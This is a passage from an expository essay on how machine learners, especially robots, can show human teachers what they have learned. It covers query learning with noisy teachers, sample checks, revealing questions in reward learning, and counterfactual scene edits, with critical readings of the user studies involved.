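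Because the teacher is symmetric, if a hypothesis is an unlucky proposal against some target, swapping their roles makes the proposal lucky. A standard theorem about two-player games then shows that the learner can randomise its proposals so that each rejection lowers the dimension with probability at least one half, whatever the target is. The dimension can fall at most L times, so the expected number of rejections is at most about 2L. In the thousand-item example, this bound is two rejections, as before.

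The result has limits that matter for human teachers. The learner has to know how the teacher chooses counterexamples, and the class of possible rules has to be finite. If the target can be any whole number, for example, and the teacher draws counterexamples mostly from small numbers, a very large target may take arbitrarily many rounds to come up. The teacher may also accept a rule that is good enough but not exactly right, so the theorem limits the length of the conversation but doesn't guarantee that the accepted rule is correct.

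Braverman and colleagues also studied users who flag an error without giving the right answer, as people often do with a language model's responses. If there are only two possible answers, the learner loses no information, because "not a wolf" means "husky". If there are a hundred possible breeds, a flag rules out only one. For k possible answers, the expected number of rounds is at most of order L × k × log k, and for some classes no learner can do better.

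More detailed answers can also reduce the number of questions a learner needs to ask. In *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries*, Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath (2025) studied programs that read an input and, if it is invalid, report where the error is. For most languages of practical interest, a learner that uses this information needs fewer queries than one told only whether the input is valid. A human teacher can give the same help by pointing out the first wrong step in a procedure.

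### Checking a sample of cases

People can rarely answer an equivalence query, because they would have to compare two rules on every possible case. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) notes that no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they always produce the same output. Angluin thought it might be unreasonable to expect correct answers from a human expert, and suggested that the learner instead test its rule on randomly drawn cases that the expert has classified. Any case the rule gets wrong serves as a counterexample, and if the rule gets them all right, the learner treats the answer as yes.

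The number of cases follows from a short calculation. Suppose the rule is wrong in a share e of all cases. One random case shows no fault with probability 1 − e, and n independent cases show none with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For this to be no more than a small chance c, n has to be about

ln(1/c) / e,

where ln is the natural logarithm. To rule out an error rate of 5% with 95% confidence, a teacher has to look at about 60 cases and find nothing wrong. Ruling out an error rate of 1% takes about 300.

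These figures assume that the teacher notices every fault. If the detection rate is d, the teacher will notice a fault in only a share de of the cases, and the number of cases needed grows to ln(1/c) / (de). A person who notices half the faults needs about 120 cases to rule out a fault rate of 5% and 600 to rule out 1%. At the tower controllers' 63% detection rate, ruling out 5% would take about 95 cases.

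The calculation also assumes that the teacher's misses are independent and that the cases come from the situations the learner will work in. Even 300 photographs of wolves in snow and huskies on grass would not reveal that the snow classifier relies on snow.

Repeated rounds require larger samples. If a learner proposes ten rules, each wrong in just over 5% of cases, and the teacher checks 60 cases each time, the chance that at least one bad rule gets through is about 40%. Angluin's method therefore makes the sample larger with each proposal. *On the Usability of Probably Approximately Correct Implication Bases* (2017) explains the usual choice, which is to hold the chance of missing a bad rule in round i to c/2ⁱ. The chances for all the rounds then add up to no more than c, however long the exchange lasts. The sample for round i becomes

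(ln(1/c) + i ln 2) / e.

With e and c both at 5%, the first proposal needs a sample of 74 cases and the tenth needs 199. A check ends at the first fault, so only a rule that passes needs the full sample. But the more rounds a learner takes to get a rule right, the more cases the teacher has to check in the last round, when the teacher is probably most tired.

Chan and Cotterell found a way for a learner to ask fewer questions when inferring a computer program from examples of what the program does. A language model proposes many candidate programs and estimates how plausible each one is. The learner then runs the candidates and asks the teacher about an input for which their outputs differ. In the wolf case, a learner considering both "wolf" and "snow" would ask about a husky in snow, and one answer would distinguish the two rules.

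The number of questions then depends mainly on how plausible the right program seemed at the start, and it doesn't grow with 1/e. On CodeARC, a set of such program-recovery tasks, the method was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than a language model working alone and used up to 10.5 fewer examples. It can still return a wrong program if the language model rates that program as more plausible than the right one and no question separates the two. A learner that never considered "wolf" would have no reason to ask about the husky. The method chooses questions that help the learner, and choosing questions that inform the human is a separate problem.

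A teacher can also look at several of the learner's answers at once. *Robust Interactive Learning* (2011) describes a version in which the learner shows its classifier with a sample of cases, and the teacher points to one mistake. In *Learning from partial correction*, Dasgupta and Luby (2017) developed a similar idea for concepts that are too large or too hard to understand as a whole, such as a neural network. In their example, a learner building a family tree of many species picks six at random, such as dolphin, elephant, mouse, rabbit, whale and zebra, and shows a biologist only the part of the tree that connects them. The biologist accepts this part or corrects one thing, for example by saying that dolphin and whale belong in a group without zebra.

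Dasgupta and Luby proved that the learner reaches a low error rate within a limited number of steps even if the teacher picks the least helpful corrections. But that number can be large, and the least helpful correction may be the one people find most natural. Suppose an office requires receipts for all expenses, and a learner begins by believing that none need one. It repeatedly shows a manager the same twenty expenses, from £5 to £100 in steps of £5. If the manager corrects the most obvious mistake, the £100 expense, a cautious learner concludes that receipts are necessary from £100 upwards. The manager next corrects £95, then £90. After ten rounds, the learner still gets half the expenses wrong. If the manager had corrected the £5 expense first, the learner would have got all twenty right at once.

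### People who had to label blurred digits

An experiment with handwritten digits showed that membership queries can be too hard for people to answer, even though they look easier because each one concerns a single case. Eric Baum had devised a method for training a neural network in which the learner makes up its own cases and asks for their labels. In *Constructing Hidden Units Using Examples and Queries*, Baum and Lang first tested it with a computer program giving the answers. The method could learn functions as complicated as randomly generated networks with 200 hidden units, the internal elements between a network's input and output. After 30 minutes of computing, it also learned to tell with 99.7% accuracy whether a string of 200 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones.

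For comparison, Baum and Lang trained networks by backpropagation, a standard method that learns from examples alone. On some of the larger problems, the networks fitted only 90% of their training examples after 150 hours of computing. Being able to ask questions was therefore a great advantage, as long as the answers were reliable.

In 1992, Lang and Baum reported an attempt to recognise handwritten digits in which people answered the learner's queries. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) explains that the attempt failed because people gave very inconsistent answers to the queries, which were typically about something like a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) adds that many of the images contained no recognisable symbol, only artificial hybrids of characters.

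The learner had a good mathematical reason to ask about such images. Given one picture of a 5 and one of a 7, it can blend them, ask which digit the result is, and repeat with a smaller gap until it finds the boundary between the two classes. A program that contains an exact boundary can answer every time, but people have no exact boundary between 5 and 7 because they don't need one to read handwriting. Angluin and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people were typically quite inconsistent about where a concept ends.

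Angluin foresaw part of this difficulty in 1988. If the cases were X-rays of possible tumours, the learner might have difficulty producing realistic images that contained exactly the features in question. Angluin suggested that an expert might do better with a more general question about a whole class of cases.

Later researchers mostly had the learner choose real examples for people to label. Some learners decide which examples to ask about as they arrive in a stream, and others pick the most informative from a large collection. Real examples at least make sense as questions, though they can also be ambiguous. Made-up cases still work well when no person has to judge them. Settles describes a "robot scientist" that designed and ran experiments on yeast and got its answers from how the yeast grew. Its materials cost a hundredth as much as those for randomly chosen experiments.

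The digit experiment tested single-case questions, but a learner that restates a concept by generating examples can have the same problem. If it shows the teacher an example that blurs two categories, the teacher's "yes" or "no" is close to a guess, so it is weak evidence of whether the learner has understood.

### Teachers who make mistakes or do not know

Angluin expected the answers to all kinds of queries to contain errors in any practical setting. If the errors are independent, the learner can repeat the question and take the majority answer, but this doesn't help when the teacher has a misconception and gives the same wrong answer every time.

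Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe (2017), in *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning*, worked out what independent mistakes cost when the teacher judges whole proposals. The teacher gives correct feedback with probability p, which must be more than one half, and may otherwise say anything, including something deliberately misleading. The learner doesn't discard a candidate after one unfavourable answer. It lowers the candidate's weight, so that a good candidate can recover from a mistaken rejection. In many settings, the main part of the expected number of rounds is

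log₂ N / (1 − H(p)),

where N is the number of candidates and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which measures how uncertain the feedback is. With 1,024 candidates, a perfect teacher needs at most 10 rounds. The formula gives about 19 for a teacher who is right 90% of the time and about 84 for one who is right 70% of the time.

The learner also has to guard against a mistaken yes, so it proposes the same candidate repeatedly and accepts it if at least half the answers are favourable. If one candidate is left, the teacher is right 70% of the time and the required overall confidence is 95%, the algorithm asks 58 times. People wouldn't tolerate that many repetitions, and their answers wouldn't be independent because they would remember what they had said. Asking 58 different people would come closer to the independence the theory requires, unless they share the same misconception.

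Angluin and colleagues studied mistakes that persist, so a repeated question always gets the same answer. In one of their models, the teacher answers some membership queries with "I don't know", and in another the teacher answers some wrongly. An adversary chooses which cases get these answers. The researchers showed that a learner can still find several kinds of rule in a reasonable time, including rules like the one for flagging mail, if the time may grow with the number and length of those cases.

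This offers limited reassurance because Angluin and colleagues assumed that the teacher still answers equivalence queries correctly. A wrong answer about one message can mislead the learner for a while, but a correct counterexample to the whole rule eventually reveals the error. Human teachers are likely to make mistakes on both kinds of query. Sampling also replaces the equivalence query with judgements about single cases, so the misconception that caused the earlier wrong answers can make the final check wrong too.

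An "I don't know" does less harm than a wrong answer. Angluin and colleagues showed that if a learner can efficiently find the rules in a class despite wrong answers, it can also do so despite missing ones. In one version of their model, the final rule may give either answer for the cases the teacher couldn't decide. That suits the blurred digits, since it hardly matters what a program calls an image that people can't read. It would be a poor choice for a medical program if the doctor's "I don't know" meant that the patient needed another test. In 1994, Frazier and colleagues proposed a model in which the learner must also reproduce the teacher's "I don't know" answers.

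Sometimes the teacher hasn't yet decided what the concept includes. In *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany*, Huang, Li and colleagues give the example of a person teaching a program to recognise web pages about basketball, who may at first be unable to say whether a page selling basketball jerseys counts. In a 2014 study by Kulesza and colleagues, people put such cases aside, saw several similar ones, and then suddenly decided how to label the whole group. Huang and colleagues assume that each new case from an undecided group brings on this decision with probability β, and show that waiting for it can add questions in proportion to 1/β. If β is 0.1, the person will see ten jersey pages on average before deciding. If the learner restated its concept before then, the teacher would have to compare it with a concept they were still forming.

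## A robot whose questions show what it has learned

A learner can also restate what it has learned through the questions it asks. When a robot asks a person to choose between two ways of doing a task, it learns from the answer, and the person learns something from the two options about what the robot has learned so far. A question that helps the robot may give the person the wrong impression, just as the blurred digits in Lang and Baum's experiment suited the program but not the people who had to label them. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, developed a way for a robot to choose questions that inform both the robot and the person, and tested the method on people.

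### Learning a reward from choices

Their main example is a robot arm that puts away dishes. Its owner wants it to stack the dishes and to carry them close to the table so that they won't break if they fall. The robot can measure two features of any motion: the height of the arm and the stacking distance, which is how far the dishes end up from the stack. It doesn't know in advance how much the owner cares about each one.

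The robot represents the owner's preferences as a reward,

R = θ · f,

where f lists the features of a motion and θ gives each feature a weight. The squares of the weights add up to one. Suppose both features run from 0 to 1, and the owner's weights are −0.6 for stacking distance and −0.8 for height. A motion that stays low and stacks the dishes scores 0, the best possible. A motion that stays high and leaves the dishes unstacked scores −1.4.

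Few people could write down such weights, and many find it hard to demonstrate a motion by steering an arm with several joints. Picking the better of two motions is easier, so the robot shows two, and the owner picks one or answers "I don't know". After each answer the robot updates its belief, which is a probability for every possible θ given all the questions and answers so far. Weights that give the chosen motion the higher score become more probable. People sometimes pick the worse motion, especially when the scores are close, so a single answer doesn't rule out any weights.

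### Why the most useful question can mislead

In the standard method, the robot chooses the question with the greatest expected information gain, the one whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about θ. Suppose the robot has settled on the right weight for stacking distance but thinks the weight for height is equally likely to be −0.8 or +0.8. It needs to find out whether the owner wants the dishes low or high.

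The arm has to come down to stack the dishes, so the robot can ask about height in two ways. It can compare a low motion that stacks the dishes with one that stays high and leaves them unstacked. Or it can compare the same low motion with one that starts high and then comes down to stack them, which averages 0.5 in height.

Showing the unstacked motion makes it easier to tell the two kinds of owner apart. Under a common model of imperfect choice, an owner who wants the dishes low would then pick the low motion about 80% of the time, and an owner who wants them high would pick it 45% of the time. If both motions stack the dishes, the figures are 60% and 40%, so the answer is weaker evidence of which kind of owner the robot has. A robot that chooses its questions only to gain information will therefore show the unstacked motion.

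The robot then appears to the owner not to have learned to stack dishes, though it would stack them if put to work at once, because the best available motion does so whichever height weight turns out to be right. The standard calculation counts only what the robot learns from the answer, so it ignores the owner's false impression.

### Counting what the person learns

To correct this, Habibian and colleagues needed a short summary of what the robot has learned. They imagine drawing many values of θ from the robot's belief, finding the best motion for each, and measuring the features of those motions. The summary, z, consists of the mean and standard deviation of each feature. In the example, the robot would always stack the dishes, and its average height would be either 0 or 0.5. So the mean and standard deviation are both 0 for stacking distance and both 0.25 for height. The standard deviation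 of 0 shows that the robot is no longer uncertain about stacking.

Because z comes from the motions the robot would perform if deployed, it is faithful by construction, at least for the features it includes. The owner can't see z, however, and has to guess it from the questions. The method assumes that people expect a robot's questions to resemble the behaviour it has learned. If two motions differ in some feature, people infer that the robot is unsure about it, and if both motions handle the feature in the same way, people infer that the robot has learned it. In the model, the probability that a robot with summary z asks a question Q is proportional to

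exp(−‖(mean of Q, spread of Q) − z‖²),

where the mean and spread are those of the features of the two motions shown. The person combines this over the last few questions to form a belief about z.

Suppose the owner initially thinks two possibilities are equally likely: the robot has the correct z, or it is unsure about both stacking and height, with all four numbers at 0.5. If the robot asks a question with the unstacked motion, the owner's belief that it has the correct z falls to 35%, and after three such questions the belief falls to 13%. If both motions stack the dishes, the belief rises to 65% after one question and 87% after three.

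The robot then chooses the question that maximises

information gained about θ + λ × the person's belief in the correct z,

where λ is a number that the designer sets. The table gives the result for a single question with λ = 1, the value the researchers recommend as a starting point.

| | One motion leaves the dishes unstacked | Both motions stack the dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Information gained about θ (bits) | 0.10 | 0.03 |
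| Owner's belief in the correct z | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.68 |

The robot gives up most of the information from that answer so that its owner is better informed. In this example, it makes the same choice for any λ above about 0.23.

A very large λ would cause the opposite problem. The robot might then show one motion that starts low and ends high, and another that starts high and ends low. The owner would see that the robot is unsure about height, but both motions have the same average height, so the robot would learn nothing from the owner's answer.

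The balance also shifts during the lesson, even when λ stays the same. As the robot learns, it has less information left to gain. Habibian and colleagues proved that its questions converge towards purely revealing ones, provided the owner's preferences stay fixed and the answers agree with them. By the end, the robot is mostly showing the person what it has learned, which is close to ordinary teach-back.

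The first test compared the methods on 100 simulated users. When questions were chosen only to gain information for the robot, these users learned no more about the robot than they did from random questions. When questions were chosen only to reveal what the robot had learned, the robot learned about as slowly as it did with random ones. The combined method did well on both measures. But the simulated users interpreted the questions with the same model that the robot used to choose them, so its success at informing them was partly built into the test.

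### What people understood from the questions

In an online survey, 50 people watched a robot arm that was learning how high to move, how far to keep from a ball and whether to finish above a bowl. After each of six sets of three questions from the robot, they rated how well it understood each preference. In half of the sets the robot was unsure only about height, and in the other half it was unsure about both height and distance from the ball. Participants were not told which preferences the robot was unsure about, but on average they gave those preferences clearly lower ratings.

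The survey included only revealing questions, so it doesn't show that people would have done worse with ordinary ones. Its averages also don't give a detection rate, because they don't show how many people misjudged a particular preference.

Two in-person studies with a real robot arm compared the combined method with ordinary questions. In the first, ten people taught the arm to stack dishes, mark targets and sort objects. They taught each task twice, once with the robot choosing questions only for information and once with it using the combined method. People found the combined questions easier to answer, more revealing and better focused on the parts of the task that were still uncertain. After eight questions, the robot played back the best motion it had learned, and people rated the motions from the two methods about equally. The more revealing questions did not obviously make the robot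 learn less well, though ten people are too few to rule out a modest difference.

The second study tested whether ten new people could tell what the robot had failed to learn. In a sorting task, the robot had to learn which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on and how far back to place it. The researchers secretly prevented it from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve questions from the standard robot, people gave middling ratings to all three preferences, including the two it had learned. With the combined questions, they recognised that the robot had learned the shelf and the distance but not the cup.

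The same ten people also taught a robot to stack dishes. It asked up to twelve questions, and they could stop and deploy it after any of them. The robot was typically ready after two to four questions, by which time its best motion scored nearly as well as the one the person wanted. When the robot asked combined questions, people deployed it after about six. When it asked standard questions, they answered all twelve, about twice as many, and never chose to deploy it, although it had been ready for at least eight questions. The misleading questions made people reject a robot that had learned the task, which is a false alarm in teach-back terms.

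### What these studies leave open

The deployment test gives less evidence about false acceptance, the more dangerous error. One of the ten people kept changing their preferences, so it is unclear when that person's robot was ready. Even if the other nine all waited until theirs was ready, the true share of people who would deploy too early could be as high as about 28%. The robot also learned so quickly that people had little time to make this mistake. A harder test would combine the two tasks by letting people deploy a robot that can never learn which cup to pick up, and counting how many do.

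The cup test has a subtler limitation. The robot's questions could show that it was unsure about the cup because its belief recorded that uncertainty. A robot that had confidently learned the wrong cup would have shown that cup in both motions. According to the researchers' model, people take such consistency as a sign that the robot has learned something, so they would then have to notice that it had learned the wrong thing. This is probably easy with a cup, but it would be harder with something in the background, like the snow behind the wolves. The studies didn't test whether people notice such errors.

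The method also requires someone to list the relevant features in advance. The dish robot considers only height and stacking distance, so its questions can't reveal that it ignores whether a cup is full. Each task had only two or three preferences. In a follow-up survey of another 50 people, questions that conveyed every preference at once were as easy to interpret as questions that conveyed one at a time, but the researchers expect this to stop being true as the number of preferences grows.

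Some participants were also unsure how to answer when one motion got the height right and the other stacked the dishes properly. The researchers had expected participants to choose based on whichever mattered more. They now suspect that a robot should vary one preference at a time when gathering information, even if it can safely show several at once.

### Playing back, demonstrating and looking

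The simplest alternative to revealing questions is playback, in which the robot performs the motion it currently estimates to be best. Playback is easy to judge, but a single performance doesn't show how certain the robot is. A robot that is confident in a low path would perform the same motion as one that picked it almost by chance. Playback also covers only one situation, and people may generalise from it wrongly.

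Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, studied this problem with a simulated self-driving car. The car's reward weighed its distance from other vehicles against aims such as reaching its goal and avoiding sharp changes of speed. An algorithm searched 21,216 highway scenes for those in which the car's behaviour would best convey these weights. A cautious car and an aggressive one drive alike on an empty road, but when another vehicle is in the way, the car has to merge in front of it or behind it, and its choice helps reveal the weights. These demonstrations could differ in several ways at once, unlike edited scenes that change one feature at a time.

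A perfect reasoner could have identified the weights from just one scene, because any other set of weights would have produced a path that was at least slightly different. Real viewers can't see such small differences. The researchers got better results by assuming that people confuse paths that look alike. They tested viewers on six new scenes, asking which of four paths the car would take in each. Scores depended heavily on the variety of the demonstrations and hardly at all on their number. People who had seen the car merge in front but never behind did worse on scenes where it should merge behind than people who had seen neither. They seemed to conclude that it always merged in front.

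Each demonstration was faithful, but people still drew a false conclusion from the set. Adding examples of the missing behaviour gave the best results. The improvement over randomly chosen scenes was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), and that figure was not corrected for multiple comparisons.

Playback and demonstrations interrupt the lesson. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) wanted a learner to show its understanding while the person was still teaching. In their online study, 87 people taught a virtual character to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. When a person picked an object, the character moved towards the bin it expected to be correct before the object went to the correct one, so each example also tested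 what the character had learned.

One version of the character could not represent shape, so it could never learn the rule for the outer ring. Seeing its guesses made teachers' estimates of how well it had learned that rule much more accurate. They gave it more examples than they had without feedback before realising that it couldn't learn the rule. This is encouraging because the dish robot's questions could not reveal that a feature was missing. But everyone taught without feedback first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

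The researchers then tried the idea on a real robot, which turned its head towards the bin it expected. They didn't tell the 17 participants what this meant. Nine worked it out, and the others thought the robot was looking at where the object had come from or nodding to acknowledge the lesson. Only those nine taught better with the feedback. The robot also turned its head more slowly when it was less confident, but almost nobody noticed.

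A teacher can easily misread a robot's movement even when its meaning seems obvious to the designer. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) had 12 people teach a robot arm to assemble a chair, an experiment they report in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*. When people had only the arm's movements to go on, they were wrong 35% of the time about which chair leg it was trying to assemble, and one person "corrected" an arm heading for the left-most leg by moving it to the right-most. When a display showed where the arm planned to go and how sure it was, nobody made this mistake. The display was either a computer monitor or an augmented reality headset, which draws markers over the real scene, combined with a wristband that squeezed when the arm was unsure.

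The experiment measured whether people knew what the arm was about to do, which is easier than judging everything it has learned. Studies in the same review suggest that a more elaborate display doesn't necessarily help people find mistakes. Diehl and colleagues (2020) found that people were equally likely to misjudge faulty motions on a screen and in augmented reality, though they preferred augmented reality. Struckmeier and colleagues (2019) found that short, focused spoken explanations helped people identify a robot's errors better than long ones did.

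### How teachers decide that a robot has learned

A teacher may also misunderstand how the robot learns, and then give it lessons it can't use. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, argue that a teacher has to estimate what the learner currently understands to notice where the learner has gone wrong. They cite research showing that how well a robot learns from demonstrations depends significantly on how accurately the teacher understands its learning process. They also warn that feedback based on the robot's performance often leaves out what the teacher intended, which leads to results that don't match that intention. For example, an owner couldn't tell from a single score for the whole dish task whether a lesson about height had worked.

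A teacher with the wrong idea of the robot may even think it is learning when it isn't. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) analysed 20 earlier studies and compared when each robot updated what it had learned with when its teacher would have thought it did. In some of the studies the robot was not learning, but its gaze and scripted responses suggested that it was, and people exaggerated their movements and adjusted their timing for it. The virtual character's guesses in the sorting study came from its current belief, so they did restate what it had learned. A scripted glance could look identical to one that reflected learning, and a teacher who watched only the robot's head could not tell them apart.

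In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of two robots early, midway and late in training, and asked how they would help. One robot was learning to clean a room and the other to push a box of medication across a table. The participants couldn't intervene, so their 204 answers describe what they would like to do, not how they adapted to a particular robot. Some compared what the robot did with what the task required ("it fails to even touch the box"), and others compared it with the robot's earlier attempts ("the robots aim has improved a lot"). A few thought the robot had mastered its task.

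It is risky to accept a robot because it has improved on its earlier attempts, since it can improve steadily while learning the wrong concept. Some participants stopped helping for a while, which is a better approach. Hilpert and colleagues treat this as a deliberate teaching choice that lets the robot practise alone or tests whether it has finished learning. The test is useful because a teacher who keeps correcting the robot may never see what it would do without help. The researchers did not check whether the people who thought a robot had mastered its task were right.

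## Edited scenes that show which feature a learner depends on

A robot's movements often show a teacher that something has gone wrong but not why. If a robot bumps into furniture on its way to a mug, the cause could be the furniture, the mug or something else in the room. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, built a system that looks for the cause by editing the scene until the robot behaves properly. The system then shows the edit to the robot's owner, who decides whether the changed feature should matter.

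### A robot that cannot fetch a glass mug

When robots fail, Andi Peng told MIT, "we don't really know why." In one example, a household robot learned in the factory to fetch ceramic and metal mugs. Its owner asks for a glass mug, and the robot crashes into the coffee table. The owner would probably suspect the table or the mug's position, because a person wouldn't expect a mug's material to affect where a robot goes.

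It would be slow for the owner to demonstrate the right movement many times with different mugs. If the material shouldn't make a difference, one demonstration is enough, because a computer can combine the same movements with pictures of mugs in every material. But the robot can't determine on its own whether the material should matter, because one owner may regard the glass object as just another mug, while another may call it a cup and want the robot to leave it alone.

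The system therefore involves the owner twice. The owner first reports the failure and demonstrates the right movement once. The system edits the starting scene, runs the robot's trained network on each edited version, and looks for one in which the robot acts as the owner did. It then shows the owner the failed attempt, the successful one and the feature that differs, and asks whether that feature matters for the task. If the owner says no, the system makes a copy of the demonstration for every possible version of the feature and retrains the robot on all the copies. If the owner says yes, it uses only the original demonstration.

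The search for the edit is a minimum-edit problem. Among the edited scenes in which the robot's actions stay close to the owner's, the system chooses the one with the fewest changed features. In symbols, it minimises

Σᵢⱼ 1[φᵢⱼ(s′) ≠ φᵢⱼ(s)]

subject to

|aₜ(s′) − aₜ*| < ε for every time step t.

Here s is the original scene, s′ is the edited one, and φᵢⱼ is the value of feature j of object i, such as the material of the mug. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the edit changes that feature and 0 if it doesn't, so the sum counts the changes. The robot's action at step t in the edited scene is aₜ(s′), the owner's is aₜ*, and ε is the largest difference the designer allows.

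Suppose the mug is made of blue glass. With a white glass mug, the robot still crashes, so that edit fails the condition. With a blue ceramic mug, it moves as the owner did. A white ceramic mug also works but requires two changes instead of one, so the system shows the owner the blue ceramic mug. An edit meets the condition only if it makes the robot move as the owner did. Removing the coffee table would prevent the crash, but it wouldn't count if the robot still went the wrong way.

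This restatement is more faithful than a sentence about mugs would be, because the system runs the actual network on the edited scene and shows what it does. It is still evidence about only one scene, and the robot might handle glass well in another room. In a thesis on the same method, *Leveraging Humans to Detect and Fix Representation Misalignment*, Peng (2023) aims to find mismatches between the robot's idea of the task and the owner's. Peng distinguishes a robot that has misjudged what its owner wants from one that doesn't know how to act in the new scene. An edit alone can't always show which problem the robot has, so the check also needs the owner's answer.

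### How well people read the edits

Peng and colleagues tested the system in three simulated settings. In the simplest, a dot had to reach a coloured goal. In the second, Minigrid, a character had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. In the third, VIMA, a robot arm placed one object on another, and the objects came in 29 shapes and 81 colours.

In a pilot study, five people tried to name the relevant features in VIMA without seeing any edits, and none did better than chance. Two chose too many features because they were unsure what would affect the robot. The other three chose too few. When the instruction was to put an object "on the blue pan", they picked the target's colour but forgot its shape, apparently because they could not imagine the target being anything but a pan. The correct features in these examples were the ones mentioned in the instruction, so the pilot suggests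 that people have trouble stating their own target concept, which is a different problem from diagnosing a robot.

In the main study, 20 participants each responded to 12 tasks, giving 240 responses. In some tasks the researchers had changed the colour or shape of an object, in others they had added a distracting object, and in the rest they had changed something the system could not edit, such as the position of the goal. Participants watched the robot fail and chose the feature they thought was responsible from a list, or answered "none" if they thought the cause was not listed.

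People who had an edited scene to compare identified the cause significantly more often than people who saw only the failure in all three settings (p < .001 in each). The difference was largest in VIMA, which had by far the most features to choose from. Peng and colleagues report the accuracies only in a bar chart, but the p values imply a sizeable gap. Each person did three tasks in the simplest setting. If ten people saw edits and ten did not, a p value below .001 would require a gap of at least 33 percentage points. If all twenty answered both with and without edits, the gap would have to be at least 17 points.

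It is unclear which of these designs the researchers used. They call the study "between-subject", which normally means that different people saw each condition. But in the procedure they describe, participants watch the failure and answer questions, are "next" shown the edited scene, and then answer the same questions again. If the same people answered twice, some of the improvement could come from a second look at the same failure, as in the wolf and husky experiment. The total of 240 fits one answer per person per task, so it doesn't show which design they used. Under either design, the test treats several answers from one person as if they came from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

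The edit also revealed most of the answer, because participants had to name the object and feature that had changed, and nothing else differed between the two scenes. When the cause was not on the list, the system found no suitable edit, and the correct answer was "none". The experiment shows that people can read this kind of restatement, which matters because many restatements are hard to read, but it is weaker evidence that they can recognise a misunderstanding.

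The study tested that judgement more directly by giving participants a goal and asking whether an edit was compatible with it. When the goal was "go to the blue object" and the edit made the object red, people should have rejected the change because colour mattered. They did so in 79% of such cases. In the other 21% they falsely accepted it, and in real use that approval would have trained the robot to ignore the colour its owner had asked for. The participants also had an easier task than real owners would, because the goal was written out for them. Real owners would have to work out what they wanted, and the pilot suggests that they often leave things out.

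Peng and colleagues then retrained the robots and found that more accurate answers led to better performance from the same demonstrations. They simulated the retraining using each group's accuracy rather than individual owners' answers. If a group was right 80% of the time, for example, the simulation would vary the correct feature 80% of the time and a random feature otherwise. Nobody in the study taught a robot from beginning to end.

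The participants also didn't supply the demonstrations, which came from an ideal demonstrator. A person's movements would fit the minimum-edit condition less closely because it compares the robot and the owner step by step. An owner who hesitates briefly or goes around the other side of a chair may match none of the edited scenes, even one in which the robot succeeds. A larger ε would tolerate such differences but might also accept edits that don't fix the problem. The researchers suggest that a measure of distance between whole paths could replace the step-by-step comparison.

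The owner's answer also can't capture many preferences. If an owner says that colour doesn't matter, the robot learns to treat all 81 colours alike. An owner who would accept a blue or green object but not a red one can't answer correctly.

### Features that are not on the list

The system can edit only the features that its designers have listed. Peng and colleagues assume that the list includes some, though not necessarily all, of the features that affect the robot, and that an image editor can change each of them. They found the smallest edit by brute force, with a shortcut that first checked whether an object's presence affected the robot. Brute force soon becomes impractical. In VIMA, one object can have 29 × 81 = 2,349 appearances, and two objects together can have more than five million.

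Suppose a robot learned to fetch mugs in a bright factory and relies on strong light, but the list of features to edit covers only the colour, shape and material of objects. If the robot crashes in a dim kitchen and no change to the mug helps, the owner learns only that the cause is not on the list.

A misleading edit would be worse. A white mug reflects more light, so changing a blue mug to white might be enough for the robot to succeed. The owner would then wrongly conclude that the robot was relying on colour and would tell it not to. The system would retrain the robot on mugs of every colour, but only in that one dim kitchen, so it might well crash again when the light changed. Some of the study's tasks had causes that were not on the list, but Peng and colleagues describe none in which an edit happened to work anyway.

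The owner might also never notice that the robot relies on light. The search begins only when the owner reports a failure, and an owner who tried the robot at midday would see it fetch the mug and have no reason to ask for an edit.

A longer list of features would help, but it would also give the search more edits that might repair the behaviour by accident. Someone would also still have to think of each feature. People are least likely to list the features they can't imagine affecting the learner, which are the ones a teacher most needs to see.

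### Edits that change a classifier's answer

Peng and colleagues took the minimum-edit problem from image classification. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) starts with two photographs that a network classifies as different birds, such as a crested auklet and a red-faced cormorant. The method searches for the fewest regions of the auklet photograph that must be replaced with regions of the cormorant photograph to change the network's answer to "cormorant". If replacing the beak is enough, the network probably uses the beak to tell these birds apart.

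Trying every combination would take too long, so the method makes one replacement at a time, choosing the one that most raises the score of the new class. It needed an average of 2.67 replacements for handwritten digits and 5.3 for similar bird species. Nobody had to list beaks or wings beforehand, because the method works with regions, not named features.

The person sees only an approximation of the edit, however. The method replaces numbers in the grid that the network computes from each photograph. To show people the edit, the researchers paste together the matching patches of the two photographs, but the network never classified that pasted picture. In one example, the method replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs, which gives a viewer little idea of what the network was responding to.

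Goyal and colleagues used the edits to teach people about birds. Graduate students who saw the edits during training later identified 78.8% of the birds correctly, compared with 71.1% for students whose only feedback was being told when they were wrong. This difference was significant only at the 87% confidence level. In this experiment people learned from the network, so the result is not evidence that people can find a network's mistakes.

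A generative network, which produces images, can make a more natural edit by redrawing the whole picture. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) notes that realistic edits remain hard to make. *Explaining in Style* (2021) describes one of the more successful attempts, StylEx. Its generator draws each picture from a long list of adjustable numbers, many of which control something visible, such as whether a face has glasses. The researchers train the generator together with the classifier so that the generator learns to draw the details that affect the classifier's answers. The system then changes one number at a time across many pictures and picks the number that changes the classifier's answers most. It sets aside the pictures on which that change had a large effect and repeats the search on the others.

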